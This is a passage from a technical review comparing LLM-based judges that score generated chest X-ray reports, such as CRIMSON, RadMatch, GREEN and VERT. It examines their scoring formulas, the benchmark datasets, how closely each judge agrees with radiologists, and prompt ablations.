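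Thirteen conditions leave out much of what a chest X-ray report can contain. *SPEC-CXR*, by Lee, Cho and colleagues, uses a list of 122 items (89 findings and 33 possible diagnoses) drawn up by three radiologists. For each item that comes up, one model call returns whether the candidate report got its presence right, whether location and severity agree, and whether a comparison with an earlier study is missing or invented. A program then counts the errors, which total three in the worked example.

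Lee and colleagues also found that their own list covered every finding and diagnosis in 81.9% of MIMIC-CXR test reports, compared with 56.8% for the standard 14-label list that CheXbert uses. More than two in five reports therefore contain a finding or diagnosis that a CheXbert-style table can't record.

When the team checked 50 report pairs by hand, the model was right about presence in 91.8% of cases but about comparisons in only 75.3%. If a report opened by naming the earlier study, the model sometimes treated every later statement as a comparison.

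*Ran Score* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses 21 labels, adding findings such as emphysema and calcification to the usual list. An open model, Qwen3-14B, marks each label as present or absent in both reports. Radiologists reviewed its mistakes and revised the prompt until the model was at least 90% accurate on every label. Its average F1 against the labels of six radiologists rose from 0.753 to 0.956, but the team measured this on the same 300 reports it used to revise the prompt, so 0.956 is probably optimistic. Ran Score is the average F1 across the labels over a whole test set. A rare finding counts as much as a common one, so poor results on rare diseases lower the score even when results on effusions are good. But the labels record only presence, so an effusion on the wrong side counts as correct.

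### CRIMSON: weighting each finding by its consequences

*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) centres on how much a mistake matters to the patient, which none of the scores so far reflects. Its judge, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, extracts only the abnormal findings from both reports and weights each one using a rubric that the team developed with heart and lung radiologists.

| Level | Weight | Meaning | Examples |
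|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1.0 | Life-threatening, or needs immediate intervention | Tension pneumothorax |
| Actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | Changes management, but not immediately critical | Lung nodule, moderate pleural effusion, consolidation |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | Minimal impact, but worth documenting | Cervical rib (an extra rib in the neck), correctly placed tube |
| Expected or benign | 0 | No impact on care | Degenerative spine changes, tortuous (winding) aorta |

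CRIMSON deliberately gives benign findings a weight of zero, so omitting them never lowers the score. Radiologists differ widely in whether they mention expected findings, and a penalty for omitting them would partly measure style. However, four non-actionable false findings weigh as much as one urgent false finding. Baharoon and colleagues explain the levels but not the particular weights, such as why an urgent finding should weigh twice as much as an actionable one rather than ten times as much.

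Unlike GREEN and FineRadScore, CRIMSON can take the patient's age and the indication into account when it sets the level. For example, a calcified aorta has weight 0 in a 75-year-old, where it is expected, but may have weight 0.5 in a 25-year-old, because it is unusually early and a doctor might want to find the cause.

#### Attribute errors and partial credit

A finding that appears in both reports counts as matched even if the candidate describes it wrongly. CRIMSON then checks it for eight kinds of attribute error:

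- location or side
- severity or extent
- descriptions of form
- measurements
- degree of certainty
- underinterpretation
- overinterpretation
- comparison with earlier studies

A significant error, meaning one that could alter treatment or management, adds a penalty of 0.5, and a negligible error adds 0. Naming the wrong lung or writing "large" instead of "small" is significant. Writing "apical" instead of "lateral" within the same lobe, or "tiny" instead of "small", is negligible.

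CRIMSON treats an error in a nodule's size as significant if it exceeds 2 mm for nodules smaller than 6 mm, or 4 mm for nodules that are 6 mm or larger. The paper cites the Fleischner Society's guidelines for these limits, but those guidelines are for nodules found on CT, which is more precise than X-ray. An error within the limits can also change a patient's care. For example, if a 7 mm nodule is reported as 10 mm, CRIMSON treats the 3 mm error as negligible, even though the two sizes are on opposite sides of the guidelines' 8 mm threshold.

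The judge converts the penalties into partial credit. A matched finding with weight w and total attribute penalty e earns:

credit = w × w / (w + e)

If a finding has no significant attribute error, e is 0 and the finding receives its full weight. A moderate effusion reported on the wrong side receives 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.25, which is half its weight.

Baharoon and colleagues defend partial credit by arguing that a draft that places an effusion on the wrong side still prompts the radiologist to look for one, whereas a draft that omits it gives no warning. This is a good argument as long as a radiologist checks the draft against the image.

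However, because the formula's penalty is always 0.5, a serious finding keeps a larger share of its weight than a minor one, so a more dangerous error can get a better score. If a pneumothorax with weight 1.0 is the only abnormal finding and the candidate puts it on the wrong side, the report scores 0.67. If the only finding is a moderate effusion, the same mistake gives 0.50.

#### The full formula

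Let C be the total credit for matched findings, F the total weight of false findings, and W the total weight of all abnormal findings in the reference. The raw score is:

S = (C − F) / W

If W is 0, because the reference is normal or contains only benign findings, S is 1 when the candidate has no false findings with any weight, and −F when it has some. If S is 0 or more, it is the final score. If S is negative, the final score is:

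CRIMSON = −A / (1 + A), where A = F − C

This keeps the score above −1 however many false findings the candidate adds.

A score of 0 means the candidate is no better than a normal template, a fixed report stating that everything is normal. Many radiologists start from such a template and add what they see. It contains no abnormal findings, so C and F are both 0. S is then also 0, unless the reference is normal too, in which case the template correctly scores 1. A score above 0 means the candidate's credit exceeds the penalty for its false findings. Baharoon and colleagues suggest that if the score is below 0, a radiologist would probably spend more effort correcting the draft than filling in the template.

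The worked example treats the pneumothorax as urgent, with weight 1.0. The rubric's own example of an urgent finding is a tension pneumothorax, so a judge might rate a small apical one lower. The effusion has weight 0.5 and the aorta 0, so W = 1.5. The misplaced effusion gets a credit of 0.25. The consolidation is a false finding of weight 0.5.

S = (0.25 − 0.5) / 1.5 ≈ −0.17

Since S is negative, the second formula applies, with A = 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25:

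CRIMSON = −0.25 / 1.25 = −0.20

By this measure, the draft is worse than the template, which is reasonable because the draft wrongly rules out a pneumothorax and reports a consolidation that isn't there. But the candidate would still score −0.20 if the patient had no pneumothorax and "No pneumothorax" were correct. A missing finding has no penalty of its own. It lowers the score only by earning no credit and by making W larger, and W drops out of the formula once the score is negative. The score is therefore most informative about omissions when it is positive.

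The patient's age can change the score. If the patient were 25 and the calcified aorta had weight 0.5, the candidate report would get full credit for mentioning it. C would rise to 0.75 and W to 2.0, and the same text would score about +0.13.

If the candidate omits the calcified aorta but is otherwise correct, C and W are both 1.5 for the 75-year-old, and CRIMSON stays at 1.0. The same omission lowers RadFact's recall to 2/3.

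These results depend on how accurately the model assigns levels. When GPT-5.2 and a radiologist both found the same type of error, they gave it the same level in 75% to 82% of cases, depending on the radiologist. Most disagreements were between neighbouring levels, but in CRIMSON, moving one level halves or doubles an error's weight, or removes it altogether.

### RadMatch: extract, match and grade in separate stages

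CRIMSON does its extraction, matching and grading in a single model call. *RadMatch* criticises this because nothing checks whether the model has skipped a finding. The RadMatch judge divides the work into three stages and stores the result of each.

In the extraction step, a model reads each report separately, so the reference can't influence how it reads the candidate. For every finding, including normal ones, it records the text, whether the finding is normal or abnormal, the side, any change since an earlier study, any measurements, and one of four significance tiers. The tiers come from the American College of Radiology's guidance on how quickly a radiologist should communicate a result.

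| Tier | Meaning | Examples from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Life-threatening, communicate within minutes | Pneumothorax, breathing tube in the wrong place |
| Urgent | Attention within hours or days | Pneumonia with consolidation, large pleural effusion |
| Notable | Needs follow-up, further tests or treatment | Smaller pleural effusion, enlarged heart |
| Routine | Needs none of these | Uncomplicated atherosclerosis of the aorta, minor scarring |

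The indication can raise a finding's tier. After an injury, "no pneumothorax" is critical because it answers the doctor's question. In a screening examination the same sentence is routine, and a candidate report may omit it without penalty.

In one call, the model matches findings that report or deny the same abnormality in the same organ. Several findings can match one, so "bilateral pleural effusions" can match separate right and left effusions. "No pneumothorax" matches "small pneumothorax", so the conflict counts as one error, not an omission plus a false finding. A wrong-sided finding also matches, but only if no finding on the correct side is available. If the reference has opacities in both lower lobes and the candidate reports only the left one, the right one counts as an omission, not a confusion of sides.

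A program then checks that every finding belongs to a match or to a list of unmatched findings, and that the model hasn't invented any. If the check fails, the program repeats the call with a list of the violations, up to two more times. If the check still fails, it keeps the valid matches and treats the remaining findings as unmatched. The program doesn't check whether the matches are medically correct.

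**Grading.** RadMatch compares ten attributes for each match. Fixed rules compare status (normal or abnormal) and laterality. The language model grades location, extent, grade, appearance, diagnosis and certainty, and RadMatch uses both rules and the model for comparison and measurement. A difference is major if it would change management and minor if the candidate is partly right. RadMatch's size rules follow treatment thresholds more closely than CRIMSON's do. For example, reporting a 7 mm nodule as 10 mm is a major error in RadMatch because it crosses the 8 mm threshold.

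Each match or unmatched finding then receives one of five verdicts:

- *correct*, if there is no difference;
- *partial*, if there are only minor differences;
- *incorrect*, if the status is reversed, there is a major difference, or the candidate hedges on a critical finding;
- *missing*, if the reference finding has no match;
- *spurious*, if the candidate finding has no match.

The main score is the *significant-error count*, the number of errors in the critical, urgent and notable tiers. Partial matches don't count as errors. When two matched findings have different tiers, the error takes the higher one, so a missed pneumothorax keeps its tier even if the candidate report describes the lung as normal.

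The candidate report in the worked example has three significant errors. The denied pneumothorax is incorrect because its status is reversed, the effusion is incorrect because it is on the wrong side, and the consolidation is spurious. The pneumothorax error counts as significant whether the finding is rated urgent or critical. The calcified aorta is correct. A candidate report that omitted only the aorta would have no significant errors, but it would have one error under a second score that includes routine findings.

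Each significant error counts as one, so a missed tension pneumothorax adds no more than a missed moderate effusion. Users who want a stricter measure can recompute the results from the stored records using only the critical and urgent tiers, without calling the model again. With Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, comparing a pair of chest X-ray reports takes 7 to 13 seconds on two consumer graphics cards. The same model agrees with radiologists about as well when given a single prompt for an error count, so the main reason to use the extra stages is the record they produce.

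### How the scoring rules rank the same mistakes

The table adds two candidates to those already scored. One is the worked example without any mention of an effusion, and the other is a copy of the reference without the pneumothorax. Lower scores are better for Jev and RadMatch, and higher scores are better for RadFact and CRIMSON. The Jev scores are calculated as if the model were certain of every answer.

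| Judge | Worked example | Worked example, effusion omitted | Only the aorta omitted | Only the pneumothorax omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadFact (F1) | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Jev (error sum) | 3 or 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| CRIMSON | −0.20 | −0.33 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| RadMatch (significant errors) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The reports in the first two columns differ only in the effusion, which is on the wrong side in one and absent in the other. RadFact gives the higher score to the report that omits it, CRIMSON to the one that misplaces it, and RadMatch scores them the same. CRIMSON's ranking makes sense for a draft that a radiologist will check against the image. If a clinician might act on the draft before anyone checks it, partial credit for the misplaced effusion is much harder to justify.

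In the last two columns, only CRIMSON and RadMatch treat omitting the pneumothorax as worse than omitting the calcified aorta, because their rubrics include the judgment that a calcified aorta rarely matters. If the patient were 25, CRIMSON's score for the report that omits the calcified aorta would fall from 1.0 to 0.75, but RadMatch's count would probably stay at zero because its prompt puts uncomplicated atherosclerosis of the aorta in the routine tier without an age limit.

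## Agreement with radiologists' error counts and ratings

RadFact and CRIMSON can rank the same two drafts in opposite orders, and their formulas don't show which ranking is right. Researchers therefore have radiologists count the errors in the drafts or rate each whole report, then calculate Kendall's tau between the radiologists' numbers and the judge's. With the signs aligned so that higher means closer agreement, published tau values for GREEN on chest X-rays range from below 0.2 to about 0.8. Much of that range comes from differences between the tests, such as which reports the researchers used, whether the radiologists counted errors or gave ratings, and whether the researchers used GREEN's score or its error count.

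### Five sets of graded reports

| Benchmark | Size | Source of the candidates | What the radiologists provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 50 references, 4 candidates each | Real reports on other patients | Error counts from six radiologists |
| RadEvalX | 100 references, 1 candidate each | One report generator | Error counts agreed by two radiologists |
| RadEvalExpert | 208 references, 3 candidates each | Three report generators | Error counts |
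| RadPref | 100 references, 2 candidates each | A report generator and a GPT model | Ratings from 1 to 5 and error lists from three radiologists |
| RaTE-Eval (paragraphs) | 1,856 pairs, 444 of them for testing | Similar reports, picked by metrics | Ratings from 0 to 5 |

Most judges have been tested on ReXVal, the dataset from Yu and colleagues that supplied the six error categories. For each MIMIC-CXR reference, Yu and colleagues used four older metrics, including BLEU and RadGraph F1, to find the best-matching reports in the training data. The candidates are reports radiologists wrote for other patients, so they may lack typical faults of generated text, such as repeated sentences. The radiologists who annotated the dataset found an average of 1.64 errors per candidate, of which 1.17 were significant.

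RadEvalX uses real generator output, but only from one early system, M2Tr. Its 100 reference reports come from the public IU-Xray collection, and two radiologists agreed on the error counts. Huang and colleagues, who built the Jev judge, noticed that the 100 candidate reports contain only 78 distinct texts, so M2Tr often wrote the same report for different patients.

Xu and colleagues built RadEvalExpert from 208 studies in three public datasets. The candidates are findings sections for 148 studies and impressions for the other 60. CheXagent, MAIRA-2 and a model trained for the CheXpert Plus dataset each wrote one candidate per study. The radiologists classified errors using the six ReXVal categories plus a seventh for inarticulate text. They found an average of 3.94 significant errors per candidate, more than three times as many as in ReXVal.

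For RadPref, Baharoon and colleagues asked three heart and lung radiologists to rate each candidate. A rating of 1 means completely wrong or clinically dangerous, 3 means partially correct with some significant errors, and 5 means clinically equivalent to the reference. The radiologists also listed the errors and how much each one mattered. The CRIMSON paper describes a mixture of candidates, including randomly chosen reports, but according to *RadMatch* every pair in the released data consists of a draft from MedGemma, Google's medical model, and a report written by a GPT model. A judge that generally prefers one of these two writers could therefore do well or badly on RadPref for reasons unrelated to individual errors.

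RaTE-Eval comes from *RaTEScore* (2024) and covers 22 parts of the body. Its sentence test has 2,215 pairs labelled with error counts. For the separate paragraph test, *RaTEScore* uses a rating because errors in a whole paragraph are hard to count. Only 36 of the 444 test paragraphs are from X-rays of any kind, so a result on RaTE-Eval has limited bearing on how well a judge grades chest X-ray reports.

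### Results for the published judges

*RadMatch* has the widest comparison on chest X-rays. Its values for GREEN, RadCliQ and BLEU on ReXVal and RadEvalExpert come from earlier papers, and the rest come from new runs.

| Judge or metric | ReXVal, all errors | RadEvalExpert, significant errors | RadPref, significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
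| GREEN (score) | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| RadFact | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.30 |
| Radiologists with one another | 0.81 | no figure | 0.77 |

RadMatch leads in every column, and on RadEvalExpert it more than doubles the next-best result. But its output is an error count, while GREEN, CRIMSON and RadFact give scores that also depend on how much the candidate got right. GREEN's output contains an error count too, and Ostmeier and colleagues found that this count's tau with the radiologists' count on ReXVal was 0.79, the same as RadMatch's. On the 148 studies in the findings part of RadEvalExpert, Bologna and colleagues got 0.561 from GREEN's error count by running its prompt on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. RadMatch's 0.52 is for all 208 studies and significant errors only, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that RadMatch's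 lead over a plain error count is small or absent.

Huang and colleagues, who had no stake in RadMatch, tested it with a different judge model, Qwen3.8-27B, alongside their own judge, Jev. On RadEvalX, the two agreed about equally well with the radiologists' total errors (0.580 for RadMatch and 0.573 for Jev), but RadMatch did clearly better on significant errors (0.491 against 0.346). On 200 pairs from RadEvalExpert, RadMatch led on both total and significant errors, scoring 0.485 on significant errors against 0.259 for Jev and 0.186 for RadFact. This supports RadMatch's advantage over the other judges that split reports into findings, at least for significant errors.

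Agreement on RadEvalExpert is low for nearly everything else. Xu and colleagues called GREEN the most reliable single metric for significant errors in their data, yet its tau of 0.18 would mean that it ordered only 59% of report pairs correctly if there were no ties. CheXbert's score correlated slightly in the wrong direction, with higher-scoring reports tending to have a larger number of significant errors. When Xu and colleagues compared candidate reports for the same study, none of their metrics tracked insignificant errors, which is the desired result for a judge meant to ignore harmless differences.

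### Why error counts match counts and scores match ratings

Bologna and colleagues also tested GREEN's score and its error count on both kinds of label. They ran GREEN's prompt once with each model, so the two columns come from the same answers and differ only in how the values are calculated.

| Judge model | Label | GREEN score | GREEN error count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | RadEvalExpert error counts | 0.332 | 0.561 |
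| GPT-4.1 mini | RaTE-Eval ratings | 0.420 | 0.197 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | RadEvalExpert error counts | 0.319 | 0.507 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | RaTE-Eval ratings | 0.344 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | RadEvalExpert error counts | 0.293 | 0.510 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | RaTE-Eval ratings | 0.432 | 0.246 |

The pattern is the same for all three models, and an example shows why. Suppose draft A matches nine findings and makes three significant errors, while draft B matches one finding and makes one significant error. A radiologist who counts errors will rank B higher, and so will a judge that counts errors. GREEN's formula ranks A higher, with a score of 9/12 = 0.75 against 1/2 = 0.50 for B. A radiologist who rates the drafts from 0 to 5 may well also rank A higher, because most of A is right and half of B is wrong.

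The mix of examinations in RaTE-Eval probably adds to the effect. Some examinations produce much longer reports than others, so a raw error count partly reflects the type of examination, while a score between 0 and 1 adjusts for report length.

VERT, which has the model give the score directly, agreed with radiologists more closely than GREEN's score did, by 0.02 to 0.08 across all three models and both datasets. But it agreed with their error counts far less than GREEN's plain error count did, scoring 0.371 with GPT-4.1 mini.

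RadPref has both radiologists' error counts and their ratings for the same reports. RadMatch agrees better than CRIMSON with the counts of significant errors, by 0.11. For the ratings, *RadMatch* follows the method of the CRIMSON paper, which compares the difference between a judge's scores for two candidates with the difference between the radiologists' ratings. Both judges get 0.64 on that test. RadMatch's whole-number counts are a disadvantage here, because it gives both candidates the same count in 26 of the 100 cases.

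Ostmeier and colleagues also showed two radiologists a chest X-ray with two generated reports and asked which they preferred. When the radiologists agreed, GREEN's score matched their preference 62% of the time and its error count 57%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 68% and 60%. The score's higher agreement fits the idea that people weigh what a report gets right, but the test started with only 100 pairs and the confidence intervals overlap heavily.

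On ratings, language models have no clear advantage over older metrics. Huang and colleagues tested 370 RaTE-Eval paragraphs and got 0.487 with RadCliQ and 0.474 with BERTScore, which compares two texts through a language model's numerical representations of their words. Jev's best result was 0.424. Bologna and colleagues left word-overlap metrics and BERTScore out of their comparison because earlier studies had found that these metrics agreed less with experts. The best result from a prompt alone in their main comparison was 0.463, for VERT on Claude Opus 4.6, but it isn't directly comparable because it comes from all 444 test paragraphs. A test on ratings should include BERTScore and RadCliQ before anyone concludes that a language model is worth the extra cost.

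### CRIMSON against GREEN

In the CRIMSON paper, Baharoon and colleagues report that CRIMSON agrees with radiologists better than GREEN does. In the VERT paper, Bologna and colleagues found that GREEN agreed better on both of their datasets with every model they tried. Results from *RadMatch* help explain the difference.

| Test | Target | GREEN score | CRIMSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, four sets of 50 (Baharoon and colleagues) | Significant errors | 0.62 to 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.71 |
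| ReXVal, all 200 (*RadMatch*) | All errors | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| RadEvalExpert, all 624 (*RadMatch*) | Significant errors | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| RadEvalExpert, 148 studies (Bologna and colleagues) | Summed errors | 0.332 | 0.264 |
| RadPref (*RadMatch*) | Significant errors | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| RadPref (*RadMatch*) | All errors | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| RaTE-Eval (Bologna and colleagues) | Ratings | 0.420 | 0.218 |

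CRIMSON's lead on ReXVal is very small. Baharoon and colleagues split the candidates into four sets, one for each metric that Yu and colleagues had used to find them. CRIMSON's tau was higher in two sets (0.68 against 0.62, and 0.71 against 0.67) and slightly lower in the other two (0.61 against 0.62, and 0.67 against 0.70). Its average lead in tau is 0.015, and the confidence intervals are 0.2 to 0.3 wide. The claim that CRIMSON leads depends mainly on Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line and was higher for CRIMSON in all four sets.

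In the same table of the CRIMSON paper, GREEN's error count has a higher tau (0.71 to 0.80) than CRIMSON's score in all four sets. Only CRIMSON's severity-weighted error total did as well or better in most of them (0.77 to 0.80). GREEN's results for two of the sets are identical, including the confidence intervals, so one of them may be a copying mistake.

On RadEvalExpert, the ranking of GREEN and CRIMSON depends on which sections are included. *RadMatch* reports GREEN ahead on findings sections (0.28 against 0.23) and CRIMSON ahead on impressions (0.17 against 0.11). On the full dataset, CRIMSON is slightly ahead. Bologna and colleagues describe a dataset of 148 studies, which matches the number of findings sections, so they may have tested only those.

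CRIMSON ignores benign findings, so it should agree less with the radiologists' totals when those include harmless errors. On RadPref, CRIMSON and GREEN are level on significant errors, but GREEN is 0.08 ahead on all errors. On ReXVal, however, CRIMSON keeps a small lead even on all errors.

The choice of judge model explains less. CRIMSON scored 0.23 on RadEvalExpert with GPT-5.2, the model its developers used, and 0.18 with the open Gemma 4 31B. Its score ranged from 0.201 to 0.264 across the three models in the VERT paper. GREEN seems to gain more from a newer model. Its distilled version does worse than the same prompt on GPT-4.1 mini, though some of that difference comes from the different subsets.

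The gap is largest on RaTE-Eval, which is also the least relevant to chest X-rays. Baharoon and colleagues wrote CRIMSON's severity levels and measurement limits for chest X-rays and warn that other kinds of imaging would need new ones, so a poor result on brain MRI reports is unsurprising. For chest X-rays, the evidence doesn't show that either judge's score is reliably better.

### Longer reports have more errors

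A report that states ten findings can contain more errors than one that states two, so a judge can agree with radiologists' error counts partly by tracking the number of findings. To measure this effect, Huang and colleagues added up the findings in the reference and candidate reports without checking whether they were correct. This finding count had a tau of 0.288 with total errors on RadEvalX and 0.261 on RadEvalExpert. The distilled GREEN did worse than the finding count on RadEvalExpert, with a tau of 0.180. Jev's tau was higher than the finding count's by 0.285 on RadEvalX and 0.137 on RadEvalExpert, so its judgments add information beyond the number of findings.

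According to *RadMatch*, the number of words in the candidate report alone reaches a tau of 0.59 on ReXVal, close to the 0.62 that GREEN's score got in the same runs and above RadFact's 0.57. This is probably because ReXVal's candidates describe other patients, so each extra sentence can add another error. On RadEvalExpert, word count reaches only 0.24, and the loss of this easy cue may explain some of the fall in every judge's results between the two datasets. Because word count alone does so well on ReXVal, a tau of 0.6 there is weak evidence that a judge understands radiology.

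Most published values are also *pooled*, meaning that researchers compare every candidate with every other candidate, including candidates for different patients. Suppose radiologists find 1, 2 and 3 errors in three drafts for a healthy outpatient, and 6, 7 and 8 errors in three drafts for a patient in intensive care. A judge that gives every outpatient draft 1 and every intensive-care draft 5 can't tell any two drafts for the same patient apart. Of the 15 possible pairs, it gets the nine pairs across patients right and ties on the other six:

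tau-b = 9 / √(15 × 9) ≈ 0.77

This judge would be useless to a developer who wants to know which of two generators writes better reports for the same patients, even though its tau is close to the best published results. The developer needs *same-study ranking*, which compares only candidates that share a reference report. This can't be measured on RadEvalX, which has one candidate per reference, but RadEvalExpert allows three comparisons for each of its 208 studies.

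Huang and colleagues measured same-study ranking as the comparisons a judge got right minus those it got wrong, divided by all 624 comparisons, with ties counting as neither. Jev scored 0.205, or about 128 more right than wrong, and the finding count scored 0.101. Both scores are well below the pooled results on the same data, which were 0.398 for Jev and 0.261 for the finding count, although the two formulas treat ties slightly differently.

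RadMatch loses much of its advantage in the same way. Its pooled lead over CRIMSON on RadEvalExpert is 0.27, but the lead falls to 0.10 (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.20) when the comparison includes only candidates for the same study. The RadMatch team concludes that part of the pooled agreement reflects which studies have more errors. Huang and colleagues' smaller sample allowed only 69 same-study comparisons. Jev did better than RadMatch on total errors there (0.246 against 0.043), but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

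Xu and colleagues also report within-study results, but their scripts keep only the studies in which a metric gives the three candidates different scores, so each metric's result covers a different set of studies. GREEN's tau of 0.195 covers 159 studies, and BLEU's 0.153 covers only 89. BLEU would look worse if the 119 studies in which it gave tied scores counted against it.

### When the order is right but the counts are wrong

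A judge can rank reports in nearly the same order as radiologists do and still miscount the errors. Bologna and colleagues compared judges' error counts with radiologists' on RadEvalExpert. Most of the judges they tested found too many significant errors when radiologists had found fewer than six, and too few when radiologists had found more, so they understated the difference between good and bad reports.

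RadMatch's main score matches the radiologists' average on ReXVal, at 1.17 significant errors per report. On RadEvalExpert it gives 2.18, compared with the radiologists' 3.94, even though its tau of 0.52 is the highest in the *RadMatch* comparison with earlier metrics. Jev instead overcounts on RadEvalX. In the tenth of reports with the highest scores, it gives an average of 8.53 errors, while the radiologists counted 5.30. The meaning of a claim that a generator makes "two significant errors per report" therefore depends heavily on which judge counted the errors and whether its counts have matched radiologists' counts on similar reports.

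Judges also find some kinds of error more reliably than others. In Bologna and colleagues' tests on RadEvalExpert, the tau between the judges' counts and the radiologists' was 0.52 to 0.59 for false findings and omissions, but only 0.26 to 0.47 for wrong locations, wrong severities and errors in comparisons with earlier studies. These rarer errors are harder to assess because most reports contain none, so a few disagreements have a large effect on the tau. They are also among the errors on which two radiologists are least likely to agree.

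### How closely radiologists agree with one another

A judge's agreement with radiologists means little unless we know how well radiologists agree with each other. The clearest evidence on what they disagree about comes from the RadMatch team's benchmark of CT reports. The team took 100 reports, 50 of the chest and 50 of the abdomen and pelvis, and had Claude Opus 4.8 write three candidate reports for each, with zero to seven planned errors. Two of four radiologists then read each candidate without knowing what the errors were.

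The two readers agreed more closely on the total number of errors (tau of 0.69) than on the number of significant errors (0.40). Although the team had planned every error to be significant, the radiologists rated only 29% of the errors they logged as significant, and they considered most of the added findings harmless. On chest X-rays in RadPref, agreement was also higher for all errors (0.89) than for significant ones (0.77), but the gap was smaller.

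Two papers seem to contradict each other about how closely the six radiologists in ReXVal agreed. Ostmeier and colleagues give an agreement of 0.81. In ReEvalMed, Li and colleagues calculated the average Pearson correlation between pairs of these radiologists. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.55 for significant errors, depending on the error category and the set of candidates, and from −0.06 to 0.32 for insignificant errors. They conclude that a high correlation with these radiologists can't by itself show that a metric is clinically reliable.

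Both sets of figures can be right because they measure different things. The 0.81 is for the total number of errors in a report, while Li and colleagues looked at each error category separately. If a candidate calls a growing effusion stable, one radiologist might record a wrong severity and another an omitted change. Their totals match, but their counts in both categories differ. Splitting errors into significant and insignificant adds another way to disagree, and many of the resulting categories have mostly zero counts, which makes any correlation unstable. Li and colleagues also analyzed 50 candidates at a time, whereas the 0.81 covers all 200, which vary more in quality and so are easier to rank.

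The 0.81 probably overstates how well any two radiologists agree, however. The GREEN paper also gives much lower correlations between experts, from 0.41 to 0.60 in one place and from 0.48 to 0.64 in another. A figure of 0.81 would make more sense if it compared radiologists with a group average, since averaging cancels out much of the variation between individuals. The paper also reports that pairs of radiologists differed by an average of 0.83 significant errors per report, in a dataset with a mean of 1.17. The pair that disagreed most differed by 1.37.

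RadMatch and GREEN's error count, both at 0.79, nearly match the agreement between experts on ReXVal for total errors, the easiest target. This doesn't show that either judge can decide which errors are dangerous as well as a radiologist can.

Agreement between radiologists isn't a strict upper limit on a judge's agreement with them either. On the significant errors in the CT benchmark, RadMatch's tau is 0.45, slightly above the 0.40 between the two readers. A judge can do this without being better than a radiologist, because each reader's count contains random variation, and a more consistent judge can agree with both readers more than they agree with each other. If each count were the true number plus independent random error, a perfect judge's Pearson correlation with each reader would equal the square root of the correlation between the readers. Applied roughly to tau, this gives a perfect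 judge about 0.63, the square root of 0.40. By that estimate, RadMatch still has considerable room to improve on significant errors.

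## Controlled comparisons of prompts, scoring rules and judge models

Published judges differ in prompt, scoring rule and model, so ranking them doesn't show which of these choices matters. Researchers test this with ablations, which change one part of a judge and keep the rest the same. The results mostly favour simple judges. Longer rubrics, extra questions and more reasoning often made no difference or lowered agreement with radiologists. Well-chosen examples and severity weights based on radiologists' rules sometimes raised agreement, though usually by less than 0.1 in Kendall's tau.

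### Four ways to turn an error list into a score

Bologna and colleagues compared four prompts that all have the model look for errors in GREEN's six categories but differ in how they produce the score. With GREEN's prompt, a program calculates the score. With the other three, the model assigns it, either with a given equation (formula), within one of five score bands (rubric) or freely (VERT). The team compared all four on the development half of each dataset and tested the best one on the other half. The table shows tau on the development halves.

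| Prompt | RadEvalExpert, GPT-4.1 mini | RadEvalExpert, Gemini 2.5 Flash | RaTE-Eval, GPT-4.1 mini | RaTE-Eval, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.350 | 0.346 | 0.409 | 0.313 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.210 | 0.375 | 0.335 |
| Rubric | 0.292 | 0.286 | 0.445 | 0.119 |
| VERT | 0.369 | 0.357 | 0.443 | 0.386 |

The formula prompt did worst on RadEvalExpert, but its weights are probably not the reason. With M matched findings, S significant errors and I insignificant errors, the two equations are:

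GREEN = M / (M + S) = 1 / (1 + S/M)

Formula = M / (M + 2S + 0.5I) = 1 / (1 + 2(S + I/4)/M)

GREEN's score depends only on S/M, and the formula's score depends only on (S + I/4)/M. Doubling the weight of significant errors changes the scores but not their order, and tau depends only on order. Given the same counts, the two equations would therefore rank reports identically if there were no insignificant errors. The I/4 term is a small change, and the radiologists' totals in this test include insignificant errors anyway.

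The other differences between the prompts are more likely causes. The formula prompt makes the model do the arithmetic, and it adds separate steps for extracting and matching findings, a strict rule about sides and a short definition of significance. Any of these could have changed the counts or introduced mistakes. A cleaner test would use a program to apply both equations to the same answers.

The rubric prompt may have a different problem. It puts reports with "multiple clinically significant errors" in the band from 0.25 to 0.49. RadEvalExpert's candidates have about four significant errors on average, so reports with two and five errors can easily share a band. The prompt tells the model to use the number and severity of errors to place a report within its band, but this leaves only a quarter of the scale to separate such reports. Bands suit RaTE-Eval better because it uses ratings,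 and there the rubric prompt matched VERT with GPT-4.1 mini. With Gemini its score fell to 0.119, so the prompt's effect also depends heavily on the model.

On the held-out halves, the team compared only VERT and GREEN. VERT led with both GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini, by 0.03 to 0.04 on RadEvalExpert and by 0.09 to 0.10 on RaTE-Eval. The team then resampled the reports 10,000 times to see how much these leads depended on which reports were included. On RadEvalExpert, VERT stayed ahead in 96% of the samples with GPT-4.1 mini and 81% with Gemini. On RaTE-Eval, it stayed ahead in at least 99% with either model. The direct mark therefore has a clear advantage for ratings and a weaker one for error counts.

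Changing only the wording had almost no effect. On RaTE-Eval, GPT-4.1 reached 0.452 with the original VERT prompt, 0.464 with different wording, 0.459 with the instructions in another order and 0.452 with a condensed version. The largest change, 0.012, is well within the statistical uncertainty of about 0.03. This suggests that a judge's results may not depend much on phrasing, although the comparison covered only one model and one dataset. The formula and rubric prompts, which changed the model's task, had effects up to 20 times as large.

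### Weighting errors by importance

In some ablations, a program can recalculate the scores from the judge's stored answers without running the model again. These are the cleanest comparisons because both sets of scores come from the same answers, including the judge's mistakes.

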